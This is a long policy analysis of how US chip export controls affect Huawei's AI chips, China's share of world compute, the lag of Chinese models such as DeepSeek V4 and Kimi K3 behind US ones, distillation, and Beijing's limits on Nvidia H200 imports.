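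| Chips in one high-speed network | up to 8,192 | up to 8,192 | 72 |

The 950DT is much closer to Nvidia's chips in memory speed than in computing speed. Per dollar, it has less than a third of the B300's computing speed but the same memory speed. Its total processing performance (TPP) is about 8,000, more than three times the H20's and half the H200's, and its memory is as fast as the H20's. This helps explain why China could do without the H20 more easily than the H200.

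Huawei makes up for weaker chips by connecting more of them. Its Atlas 950 cluster, due in late 2026, links 8,192 chips, which on paper match about 1,200 of Nvidia's B300s, or 17 of its 72-chip racks. But any chip in an Nvidia rack can exchange data with any other at full speed, while data in the Atlas may have to pass through several shared connections that can become congested. The Atlas's real speed therefore depends on how well the software keeps related work on neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements needed to judge this.

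Later Ascend chips may perform better than Epoch AI's model assumes. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) notes that Huawei presented a faster roadmap in September. *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* (Shilov, 2026) reports that a planned cluster of 15,488 chips would perform 120 quintillion operations a second. If that figure refers to 4-bit arithmetic, each chip would perform about 7,700 trillion operations a second, almost four times as many as the Ascend 950 and about twice what Epoch AI expected. Nvidia's Rubin would still be more than four times as fast, and faster chips would not relieve the memory shortage.

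Huawei's chips also use more electricity for the same work. The difference is easiest to measure in phones, where Ahmad and Wagner found that Apple's low-power core was 20% faster than Huawei's fastest core on whole-number calculations while drawing 1 watt instead of 4.5. Apple's core therefore did more than five times as much work per watt. Part of the difference comes from Huawei's older manufacturing process and the rest from its designs. Inefficiency matters less in data centres because China has plentiful electricity. Even so, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate from satellite images, in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, that Huawei's flagship site has about 7% of the computing power of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2.

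Software widens the gap further. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming system, and Huawei's equivalent, CANN, is years behind. The Chinese developer DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends with help from Huawei's engineers, but could not complete a run and went back to Nvidia. Huawei wants Ascend to run every AI model, according to The Irish Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's answer to Nvidia AI chips* (2026), and it designed the 950 to be programmed more like an Nvidia chip. The chip controls push Chinese developers to use CANN, which should improve as they use it more and report its faults.

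### Whether the controls sped up self-sufficiency

Controls have given Chinese manufacturers customers they would otherwise have had to win from foreign competitors. Before 2020, Huawei was among the first companies to use TSMC's newest processes, and SMIC had little chance of getting Huawei's best orders. SMIC now has a captive AI market, according to James (2026) in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*. Its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 36% higher than a year earlier, and its profit nearly tripled. Huawei also had to develop its own chip-design software after it lost access to the American programs. Industry observers quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times (Ma, 2026, *SMIC’s Q3 net profit more than doubles*) call the shift to domestic chips irreversible whether Washington tightens or relaxes its controls.

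If they are right, lifting the controls would not undo the shift, but that doesn't show that the controls caused it. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014, and CXMT was founded in 2016. SMIC was shipping 7 nm chips by the summer of 2022, so the rules issued that October cannot explain that achievement. Huawei's loss of access to TSMC in 2020 may have contributed to it.

Revenue is also a poor measure of progress at the leading edge. *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one* (Hsiao, 2026) argues that the foundries' results in the first half of 2026 show strength in older chips, while China remains behind in lithography and advanced measuring equipment. McGuire blames the equipment controls for keeping SMIC at 7 nm.

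The dates support McGuire. MERICS, a German research institute on China, puts SMIC about five years behind TSMC at 7 nm. TSMC was making 5 nm chips in 2020, and the first Ascend likely to use a SMIC process of similar density is due in late 2028, eight years later. A phone chip may reach that density sooner, but SMIC is falling further behind. The controls seem to have sped up the replacement of foreign suppliers where Chinese companies were already close, as in design software. They seem to have slowed the manufacture of advanced chips, which depends on machines that China cannot yet build.

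This complicates Pham and Scholten's argument that China would lose less in a war because controls drive it to replace foreign suppliers. Even on optimistic assumptions about memory, Epoch AI expects Huawei's output in 2030 to be only 12–18% of Nvidia's in 2028. But China does not have to match Nvidia to become less dependent on Taiwan. Ahmad and Wagner point out that domestic chips could matter strategically once they are good enough for phones, networks and running AI models, and China is much closer to that than to making the best chips for training.

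## The effect on Chinese AI models

Chinese AI laboratories have fewer and weaker chips than their American competitors, yet on most measures their best models of 2026 were only a few months behind. One possible reason is that chips matter less than American officials assumed. Another is that Chinese companies partly made up for the shortage by smuggling chips, renting them abroad and training on the output of American models.

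### How a shortage of chips slows a laboratory

A laboratory with less compute has to do smaller training runs. A tenth of the compute means a tenth of the parameters, a tenth of the tokens or some cut to both. Evidence of this would be a laboratory postponing a large model or releasing a smaller one in its place, and the Beijing company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu) did both in November 2026. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), it had planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, that month. It instead released GLM-5.4, which builds on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. But Moonshot, another Beijing laboratory, had released a model with 2.8 trillion parameters in July, so the shortage does not rule out very large models.

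Scarce chips also mean fewer experiments. Laboratories try new methods on small models before they commit to a large run, and many of these trials fail. With fewer chips, a laboratory takes longer to find the methods that work. Signs of this would be longer intervals between models, or researchers waiting for chips. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has played down the effect on early-stage research, saying it needs ideas and very few chips. His remark is from Momentum Works' *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng’s fundraising meeting* (2026), a translation of a leaked recording that DeepSeek has not confirmed.

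A laboratory short of chips can also serve fewer users, so it may limit use, raise prices or design its models to be cheap to run. DeepSeek has taken the last approach. *DeepSeek launches smaller but faster AI model* (China Economic Review, 2026) reports that the company's V4.1-Flash, from September 2026, has a new architecture meant to answer faster and serve more requests at once. *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that its newest model, an October update called V4.1-Flash-1017, finishes tasks faster and with shorter outputs. These savings are weak evidence of a shortage, because a company with plenty of chips would also want them in a price war.

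Losing users can hurt later models too. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) argues that only real AI revenue brings in more investment, and that companies with many users may be able to train directly on those users' feedback.

### Shares of the world's compute

About 72% of the AI compute added worldwide since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Epoch AI used customs records to trace the chips and included Chinese-made ones. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, which counts purchases instead, estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Each of the largest American cloud companies owned more, and the Chinese share was falling.

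Smuggling could explain much of the difference between 5% and 10%, because smugglers buy chips outside China. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents, and 5% of that is about 860,000. If those 860,000 include no smuggled chips, adding Epoch AI's central smuggling estimate of 660,000 brings China's share to about 9%. Epoch AI's low and high estimates would bring it to 7% or 14%.

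A chip's H100-equivalent is its top speed on 8-bit numbers divided by that of Nvidia's H100. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* uses the same unit but cautions that speed alone is an incomplete measure. The unit ignores memory, networks and software, so it overstates how useful Huawei's chips have been for training. Other errors understate China's share. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats data on Chinese computing clusters as lower bounds, because the data include only verified systems and China discloses little. Counts of chips inside China also omit those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

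What a Chinese laboratory can train depends on its share of the country's chips as well as the total. Huawei's flagship data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has chips equivalent to about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). In 71 days at full speed, those chips could do as much arithmetic as the Grok 4 training run required. China has enough hardware for some very large runs, but many companies compete for it. Liang complained to investors that China spreads its resources thin because far too many of its companies build their own models, while in the United States "maybe three" do. American laboratories also get only part of their country's chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* finds that most of the world's AI compute probably goes to users other than frontier labs.

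### How far the models trail

Researchers usually express the gap between models as a lag, meaning the time since a leading model first performed as well as the newer one does now. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government testing centre, estimates it with a method from school examinations. It gives every model an ability score and every task a difficulty score, and fits both to the results:

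chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

CAISI (2026) estimated the ability of 35 models using 16 benchmarks, which are standard sets of test tasks. It found that DeepSeek's V4 Pro, released in April 2026, performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model, released in June, performed about as well as an OpenAI model from December 2025.

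Other measures compare open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, with closed ones. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so this is close to comparing China with the US. Epoch AI (2026) combines many benchmarks into a single index. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, the blogger yaroslavvb uses the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, to find the earliest closed model with the same score as an open one. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) measures models' skill at cyberattacks, and Clark (2026) reports its results in *Import AI 465*.

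| Measure | Chinese or open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, five fields | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 2 |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 2.2 |
| CAISI, overall | GLM-5.2 | about 6 |
| CAISI, cyberattacks only | GLM-5.2 | about 4 |
| Artificial Analysis index, from yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | 3.4 |
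| UK AISI, cyberattacks only, from Clark | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI index | best open-weight models since January 2026 | 4 on average |

Moonshot's Kimi K3, released on 16 July 2026, seemed to have almost closed the gap with US models. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* reported that it trailed only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on Artificial Analysis's tests, and quoted Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute as writing that China had caught up. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 placed above Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, on Arena, a site that ranks models by users' preferences.

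A week after the release, the two governments' institutes published a less favorable assessment. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a 32-step attack on a simulated company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models averaged between 28 and 29. In a test with 41 known weaknesses in browser software, the best American models took full control in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 in none. The institutes called these results preliminary because they had run only a few tests.

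Kimi K3 still did better than GLM-5.2, which had been the most capable open-weight model at cyberattacks. UK AISI and CAISI scored it at 32% on the browser test, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, while the most capable closed models did so in six or seven.

Chinese developers rate their own models more highly than outside testers do. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found that it scored well below the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test. DeepSeek says V4.1-Flash beat Kimi K3 on several benchmarks and Anthropic's Opus 5 on some, according to China Economic Review.

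### Why the lags differ

The estimates for V4 Pro range from two to eight months mainly because they use different tests. On a public set of competition mathematics problems, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5, the best American model in CAISI's comparison, both scored 96%. On PortBench, a private test in which a model rewrites a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests, and the answers may end up in its training data. *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found open-weight models 8 to 10 months behind on private benchmarks but only 4 to 6 months behind on public ones.

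Easy tasks also hide differences between models, so an index with many of them makes the weaker model look closer to the stronger one. CAISI rates V4 Pro at 800 and GPT-5.5 at 1,260 on a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten, so the 460-point difference multiplies them by about 14. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 20% of the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 78% of the time. On tasks that V4 Pro solves 95% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach 99.6%, a difference that a short test could easily miss.

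CAISI's figure deserves more weight than DeepSeek's. CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, while DeepSeek chose which ones to publish. CAISI also reproduced one of DeepSeek's scores to confirm that it was running the model properly. But CAISI is part of a government competing with China, and outsiders cannot repeat its private tests.

The lag in months also depends on how fast the leaders are improving. Suppose a Chinese model is 20 points behind on some scale. If the leaders gain 2 points a month, the model is where they were ten months ago. If they speed up to 5 points a month, the same 20 points will soon be a lag of only four months. The lag can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this backward-looking gap from a forward-looking one, the time the follower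 will need to reach the leaders' present level. Chips probably matter more for the forward-looking gap, but nobody can measure it until the follower reaches that level.

### DeepSeek's V3 and R1

DeepSeek is the best-known example of how efficiency can make up for missing chips. In December 2024, seven months after OpenAI released GPT-4o, DeepSeek released V3, which matched it in a comparison in SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up?* DeepSeek said V3's training run cost $5.6 million. In January 2025 it released R1, a version of V3 trained to reason step by step.

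V3 takes relatively little computing power to train, partly because it is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. It uses 37 billion of its 671 billion, so a training step takes about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would if the model used them all.

Allen's *Written Testimony* to a US House committee explains that the $5.6 million covers only the final successful run, priced at $2 per chip-hour, which implies about 2.8 million chip-hours. The figure excludes the hundreds of earlier experiments that led to the design, the later fine-tuning and the cost of serving users. It therefore shows that DeepSeek needed little compute for one run, but doesn't show how much it needed for research.

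DeepSeek trained V3 on the H800, a good American chip that Nvidia had designed to avoid the 2022 licence requirement. V3 is thus partly a product of the gap in the 2022 rule, and a poor test of how a laboratory would fare if the controls had worked as intended.

Since then DeepSeek's models have stayed efficient but have not caught up with the best. In 2025 the company tried and failed to train R1's successor on Huawei's chips, though Huawei's engineers had more success using the chips for inference, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). *DeepSeek unveils new AI model tailored for Huawei chips* (Baptista, Wang and Pan, 2026) describes V4, unveiled in April 2026, as the result of close work with Huawei, but a model tailored to a chip was not necessarily trained on it. V4 Pro was cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of CAISI's seven cost tests, but it was eight months behind the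 best models.

DeepSeek's efficiency gains also help its competitors. It publishes its models, so an American laboratory can adopt the same methods and apply them to far more chips. If both sides need half as much compute for a given result, the one with ten times as much compute can still do ten times as much. Efficiency keeps a laboratory with few chips competitive, but it closes the gap only if the laboratory keeps finding improvements that its competitors lack.

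### What the laboratories say

Liang told investors in May 2026 that only a shortage of compute was keeping the top Chinese laboratories from catching up, as summarised in Trivium China's *Leaked DeepSeek transcript lays bare China’s compute bottleneck* (2026). He expects the United States to keep its lead in capability for now, according to ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis*. He also said that Huawei had allocated DeepSeek 16,000 Ascend 950s, fewer than it sold to bigger internet companies. He said those companies needed the chips more because DeepSeek could "acquire some noncompliant chips".

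16,000 Ascend 950s have about the same total processing performance as 8,000 H100s. If the Ascends ran as efficiently as Nvidia's chips, they could repeat DeepSeek-V3's final training run in about two weeks. A run the size of Grok 4's would take them almost two years at full speed.

DeepSeek does not seem to be short of money. Its second funding round had reached 105.5 billion yuan, about $15 billion, by November, according to TMTPost's *梁文锋下山，DeepSeek在找什么？*. DeepSeek had told prospective investors in July that it was suspending the round, days after Liang's remarks spread online (Fan and Li 2026, *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts*). At an assumed $20,000 per chip, 16,000 Ascends would cost $320 million, so supply rather than money probably limits how many it buys.

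Liang attributed the gap in post-training, the stage that turns a raw model into a useful assistant, mainly to high-quality human-labelled data rather than chips. American companies started on this earlier, with more money and more chips, but he thought Chinese companies could largely catch up within a year at a pace "that isn't set by money or cards". He was speaking to investors, which gave him a reason to present the company's problems as temporary.

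The Business Times reported, citing people familiar with Moonshot, that the company's usual six months between major releases could stretch to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing. Z.ai had hoped to finish GLM-5.5 by the end of 2026, but one person said the November rule on rented computing could delay it until 2027. These are anonymous forecasts made within days of the rule, and companies may still find other suppliers.

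### Distillation

Chinese laboratories can also save compute through distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model many thousands of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the experiments and training that made those answers good, and the owner's chips generate them.

Collecting answers for distillation costs little. OpenAI charged $4.50 per million tokens of output from GPT-5.4 mini, so a billion tokens would cost $4,500. A top model might cost ten times as much, or $45,000. But distillation replaces only part of the work, because the developer must still train a capable base model on its own chips.

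CNAS (2026) argues that distillation frees Chinese developers' limited compute for other uses and lets them improve faster than they could alone, though on this account China remains a follower. Once one Chinese laboratory has gained a skill this way and published its model, others can distil from that model.

American officials have accused Moonshot of distilling Kimi K3 from Claude Fable 5, according to CTV News' *As AI grows more powerful, a U.S.-China feud threatens safety efforts*. China's Ministry of Commerce rejected the claim and called distillation widespread in both countries (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026). Fable 5 came out in June and Kimi K3 in mid-July, which would have left time to distil in the last stages of training but hardly to build a 2.8-trillion-parameter model from scratch. An expert told DW that much of Kimi K3's success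 came from Moonshot's talent, infrastructure and resources.

The delay of GLM-5.5 is better evidence that distillation matters. One of the people who spoke to The Business Times said that increasingly effective safeguards against distillation at OpenAI and Anthropic have contributed to the delay. If that is right, part of China's earlier progress depended on access to American models, which the chip controls did not restrict.

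### What would have happened without the controls

Nobody can directly measure the effect of the controls, because nobody can observe the models that Chinese laboratories would have built with free access to chips. The simplest substitute is to track how far Chinese models lag behind American ones over time. By yaroslavvb's calculation from Artificial Analysis's index, the lag fell from 9.8 months for DeepSeek's V3 to 3.4 months for GLM-5.2, while Washington on the whole tightened its rules. This does not show that the rules failed, because Chinese companies reduced their effect over the same period by smuggling in chips, renting others abroad and distilling American models. The controls therefore look weaker than they would be if Washington could enforce them fully.

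The lag also has other causes, which make the controls look more effective than they are. China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined, according to Epoch AI, so some of them would have bought fewer chips than their American competitors even in a free market. Labelled data and the number of competing laboratories also affect the lag. Alvin Graylin, quoted by DW, says the controls forced Chinese companies to become "more creative and efficient", which would offset part of the harm.

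The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that three million H200s would have given China more computing power in 2026 than it could produce domestically until 2028 or 2029. It expects such sales to help Chinese laboratories close the gap with American ones, but it cannot observe how many months they would gain, so this effect is less certain than the increase in computing power.

The events of November 2026 offer a better test, because access to foreign chips shrank suddenly. If each new Moonshot model comes out four months behind the leaders, and the leaders advance steadily, Moonshot's best model will be seven months behind on average with a release every six months, and ten months behind with a release every twelve. A three-month change in the average lag should be visible by the end of 2027.

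Even this test has a flaw, because Chinese laboratories are losing chips and access to American models at the same time, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access* reports. Comparing companies could help separate the two causes. If chips are the main problem, laboratories that rent computing should slow down more than those with large supplies of Huawei's Ascend chips. If losing the ability to distill American models matters more, laboratories that depended on those models should slow down even if they have plenty of chips.

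The evidence so far suggests that the controls have had a modest effect on the quality of Chinese models, most likely a delay of several months. Chinese companies have paid for smuggled and rented chips and taken legal risks to get them, which they would be unlikely to do if the chips made no difference. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* predicts that they will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. But the measures of the lag all put it at less than a year in 2026. Unless China would otherwise have taken the lead, the controls cannot have delayed it by more than that, and some of the lag has other causes.

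The controls have probably had a larger effect on how widely Chinese companies can offer their models. A company can learn a method from a published model or copy skills by distillation, but it still needs chip time for every answer its model gives a user.

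## Beijing's strategy for its domestic chip market

Chinese AI companies could train and serve more models now if they bought every foreign chip that Washington allows, but Beijing often stops them. Keeping the chips out gives Chinese chipmakers customers, revenue and practice, which should make their products better in a few years.

Companies would be slow to make that sacrifice on their own. One that switches to Huawei's chips has to deal with failed training runs and spend months rewriting software, but much of the benefit goes to Huawei and its later customers, because Huawei fixes the faults that early customers report. Each company therefore has a reason to let others go first, and the government has tried to overcome this with orders and subsidies.

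### From the H20 to the H200

Beijing began discouraging purchases of the H20 in the summer of 2025, within weeks of Washington deciding to allow sales again. On 31 July China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the chip, and in August officials urged companies to avoid it, especially for government work. The Financial Times reported that Chinese leaders were offended when Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, said the aim was to get Chinese developers addicted to American technology. In September the regulator told large companies to stop testing and ordering the RTX Pro 6000D, a weaker card Nvidia had designed for China.

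The H200 was harder to turn down because it is a far better chip for training. *Game-changer?* (Feng, 2026) reports that Beijing still deliberately restricted purchases in early 2026, after Washington had approved exports. In May Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said the company had earned nothing from the H200 in China and that she did not know whether Beijing would let any in.

In July, Beijing relented slightly and told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could buy a limited number of H200s, perhaps fewer than 200,000 in total, according to The Straits Times' *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (2026). Each company had to state how many chips it needed and why Chinese chips would not meet that need. Analysts told Feng that the government wanted to relieve a shortage of chips for training while domestic chipmakers improved their own.

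The first deliveries followed in August, when ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s. The state planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, approves every purchase, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*. Beijing wanted companies to keep most of the US-licensed chips off the mainland. Regulators told companies they could use the chips in Hong Kong, but the city has too few data centres and limited power, according to now財經's *中國傳准輝達H200晶片進口 字節騰訊各獲1萬枚*.

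By early November about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, according to two people cited in AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026). The table compares how many chips Washington allowed with how many Beijing let in. The first row is the number of licensed companies, roughly ten, multiplied by the most each could buy.

| H200s in 2026 | Number |
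|---|---|
| US licences | up to about 1 million |
| Total that Beijing was considering in July | possibly under 200,000 |
| Deliveries reported by November | about 10,000 each to several companies |
| Waiting in Hong Kong in November | about 600,000 |

At full speed, 10,000 H200s could train the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 in about a week, but would need 19 months for a run the size of Grok 4's. All 600,000 waiting chips could do the larger run in ten days. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), they equaled about 1.2 million of Huawei's Ascend 950s, or most of what Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. Beijing was therefore giving up a lot of computing power to protect its chipmakers.

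Eleven days after that report, Nvidia announced that it would stop shipping licensed H200s to China. Its motive may have been partly commercial, since it had little reason to send more while so many stockpiled chips were waiting for Beijing's approval.

The Straits Times reports two official motives that recur in these accounts: Beijing feared that a flood of American processors would hold back China's own chip industry, and it saw them as a possible cybersecurity risk. Asked publicly about the H200, a spokesperson for the Chinese embassy in Washington said only that China favours cooperation and opposes the "weaponisation" of technology and trade. Most of the details come from unnamed officials and company employees, so the quantities are less certain than the general direction of policy.

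### Rules, subsidies and software

Import approval is Beijing's most flexible tool, because officials can allow more imports when laboratories fall behind and fewer when domestic supply improves. Companies need this approval even for Nvidia products that comply with the US limits, as 劉 (2026) reports in *2026上半年數據！輝達中國AI晶片出貨大減44% 市佔1/3強*.

Data centres that have received state money face a stricter rule. Reuters reported in November 2025 that the government had told new projects of this kind to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove installed foreign chips or cancel orders for them, while officials would decide case by case on projects further along. The rule matters because public money is common in this industry, with Reuters counting more than $100 billion of state funding for AI data centres since 2021.

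Subsidies lower the cost of complying. In 2024 the city of Beijing offered to pay part of the bill for companies that bought Chinese AI chips. Several provinces with many data centres, including Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia, later cut electricity bills by up to half for large sites that used domestic chips, according to the Financial Times. Companies had complained that Chinese chips needed 30–50% more electricity than the H20 to produce the same number of tokens. With electricity at half price, a site with Chinese chips would pay 25–35% less than one running H20s at the full price:

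1.3 × 0.5 = 0.65 and 1.5 × 0.5 = 0.75

The saving is still small compared with the price of the hardware. At an assumed 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, a chip that draws one kilowatt all year uses about $530 of electricity, so halving the bill saves about $260 a year. Epoch AI assumes that an Ascend 950DT costs $20,000. Cheap power removes one complaint about Chinese chips, but companies would hardly choose them for that reason.

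The government also invests directly in the industry through the national chip fund, whose third phase started in 2024 with 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). This money probably matters more in the short run than the rules for data centres. Huawei already has more orders than it can fill, so guaranteeing it more customers does not increase production, while funding factories and memory eventually could.

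Software is a separate obstacle. Huawei announced in August 2025 that it would publish the source code of CANN, its alternative to Nvidia's CUDA, so that outside programmers could repair and extend it. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, a government-backed laboratory, instead offers FlagOS, which lets a programmer write each operation once in a general language and translates it into instructions for chips from several makers. This helps smaller companies such as Cambricon and Hygon, which cannot expect every developer to learn their systems. But the translated code usually runs slower than code written for one particular chip.

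### Market shares in 2026

Nvidia is still one of the two largest suppliers of AI chips in China, but estimates of its share range from almost nothing to a third. The table gives the main estimates. TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports the figures from the research company IDC, which counted shipments of data-centre chips. ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026) reports the estimates by the investment research firm Bernstein.

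| Estimate | Nvidia | Huawei | Other Chinese suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|
| IDC, first half of 2026 | 34% (678,000 chips) | 28% (572,000 chips) | T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4%, Hygon 3% |
| Bernstein, 2025 | about 40% | about 40% | not given |
| Bernstein, forecast for 2026 | about 8% | about 50% | not given |

T-Head belongs to Alibaba and Kunlunxin to the search company Baidu, so two of China's largest buyers of AI chips also design their own.

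Jensen Huang has told investors that Nvidia's share fell from 95% to zero, but IDC puts it at 34%. 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026) notes that IDC did not say which products it counted or whether they include banned Blackwell chips. Hardly any can have been licensed H200s, because the first sizeable deliveries of those came in August. Some may have been older stock or weaker cards that needed no licence, and others may have reached China illegally. Huang may be counting only authorised sales of Nvidia's better data-centre chips, while IDC seems to count much more.

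Nvidia's shipments fell by 44% from a year earlier, or about 530,000 chips. Huawei's rose by less than 272,000, so it replaced at most about half of that loss. Nine of the 11 Chinese suppliers that IDC follows also grew. Radar Digital's *Nvidia falls to 34% in China and Huawei reaches 28%* (2026) reports that accelerators other than GPUs, most of them Chinese, reached 1.016 million units, just over half of the total.

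Some analysts expect domestic chips' share of the Chinese market to keep growing and reach 90%, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's homegrown AI accelerators to supply 90% of the country's domestic market*. But a count of chips gives an Ascend and an H200 equal weight and does not separate them by use. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, finds that Nvidia still leads in frontier training, where chip quality matters most.

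### How AI companies adapt

Officials want companies to use their H200s for training and Chinese chips for inference. The split makes technical sense because Chinese chips are closer to the H200 in memory speed, which matters more for inference, than in arithmetic, which matters more for training. A company would need about 1,200 Ascend 950DTs to match 1,000 H200s in memory speed, but about 2,000 to match them in arithmetic. Training also demands more of the software, and the immature parts of Ascend's software can make it fail, as happened when DeepSeek tried to train a model on Ascends in 2025. The split is a response to scarcity, since a company with enough H200s would have little reason to maintain its software for two kinds of chip.

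Some companies also design their models for Chinese hardware. When DeepSeek released V3.1 in August 2025, it said it had chosen a number format called UE8M0 for the next generation of Chinese chips. A model can store its parameters in very few bits if each group of them shares a scale factor. In UE8M0 that factor is always a power of two, so a chip can apply it by adding to the exponent instead of doing a full multiplication. Nvidia's Blackwell chips support the same format, so the choice did not tie DeepSeek to Huawei.

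DeepSeek adapted its V4 model to Huawei's Ascend chips, and Paul Triolo, a consultant quoted by ABC News, thinks the two companies are probably working hard to train future models on domestic hardware. Phelix Lee, an analyst at Morningstar, does not expect an abrupt switch. Chip scarcity and political pressure are both likely reasons for this work. A company that expects Washington or Beijing to cut off its Nvidia chips would prepare the same way even if it had plenty today.

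ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have also ordered more than three million RTX PRO 5500 cards, which Nvidia designed for workstations, at about $11,400 each, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). Total orders from China exceeded six million, twice as many as Nvidia reportedly expected to make worldwide in 2027. Buyers may have ordered more than they needed because they expected Nvidia to ration supply, and one person said customers might get only 5–10% of what they requested. Radar Digital's *Nvidia* (2026) reports that companies expected to receive only tens of thousands of cards by early 2027.

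These orders are among the clearest signs of scarcity, because companies with free access to data-centre chips would not buy workstation cards by the million. Prices are another sign. AsiaOne reports that by the end of October a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the mainland's unofficial market, about three times as much as a year earlier. That is over $100,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the rest of the server.

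Low prices for using Chinese models are harder to attribute to chip scarcity. A company short of chips would normally charge more to reduce demand to what it could serve. Z.ai did this in early 2026, when it limited daily sales of its coding subscription and then raised the price by at least 30%. Low prices more likely reflect competition among many Chinese developers, although scarcity may have contributed indirectly by pushing them to build models that need less computing per answer.

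Publishing a model's weights also helps a company that is short of chips. Anyone, including American cloud companies with chips that no Chinese laboratory may buy, can then run the model on their own hardware. The developer gains users and a reputation without serving every request itself, though it earns nothing directly when others run the model. A chip shortage probably makes publishing weights more attractive, but it cannot be the whole explanation, because Meta published its Llama models while it had some of the world's largest stocks of Nvidia chips. Foreign customers may also trust a Chinese model more if they can run it on their own computers and keep their data there.

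### Huang's argument about market share

Huang argues, much as David Sacks did over the H200, that the United States strengthens Huawei and loses leverage by leaving the Chinese market. Developers who can't get Nvidia chips learn to write for CANN, and Huawei can eventually sell the resulting chips and software abroad. Huang says the controls have forced Nvidia to hand Huawei a market worth $50 billion, according to 凤凰网. That is almost a quarter of Nvidia's revenue in its last full financial year, so he has a strong commercial reason to argue this. When news of the large RTX orders broke, Nvidia again blamed "outdated" US rules, as Stan reports in *Nvidia blames “outdated” curbs as China orders $35bn of RTX PRO 5500s* (2026).

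Events since 2025 support part of this account. Huawei's market share has grown, DeepSeek has adapted a leading model to Huawei's chips, and more people are writing software for them. Beijing also fears that imports would hold back its chip industry, which suggests that Chinese officials, like Huang, expect Nvidia's sales to hurt Huawei.

But that same fear makes his remedy doubtful. Beijing can refuse any quantity of American chips that it believes would seriously weaken Huawei, as it did for most of 2026. It will mostly admit chips that help its laboratories more than they hurt its chipmakers. Washington therefore cannot win back the market just by issuing licences, and relaxing the rules may give China the chips it most needs for training while Huawei keeps its inference customers.

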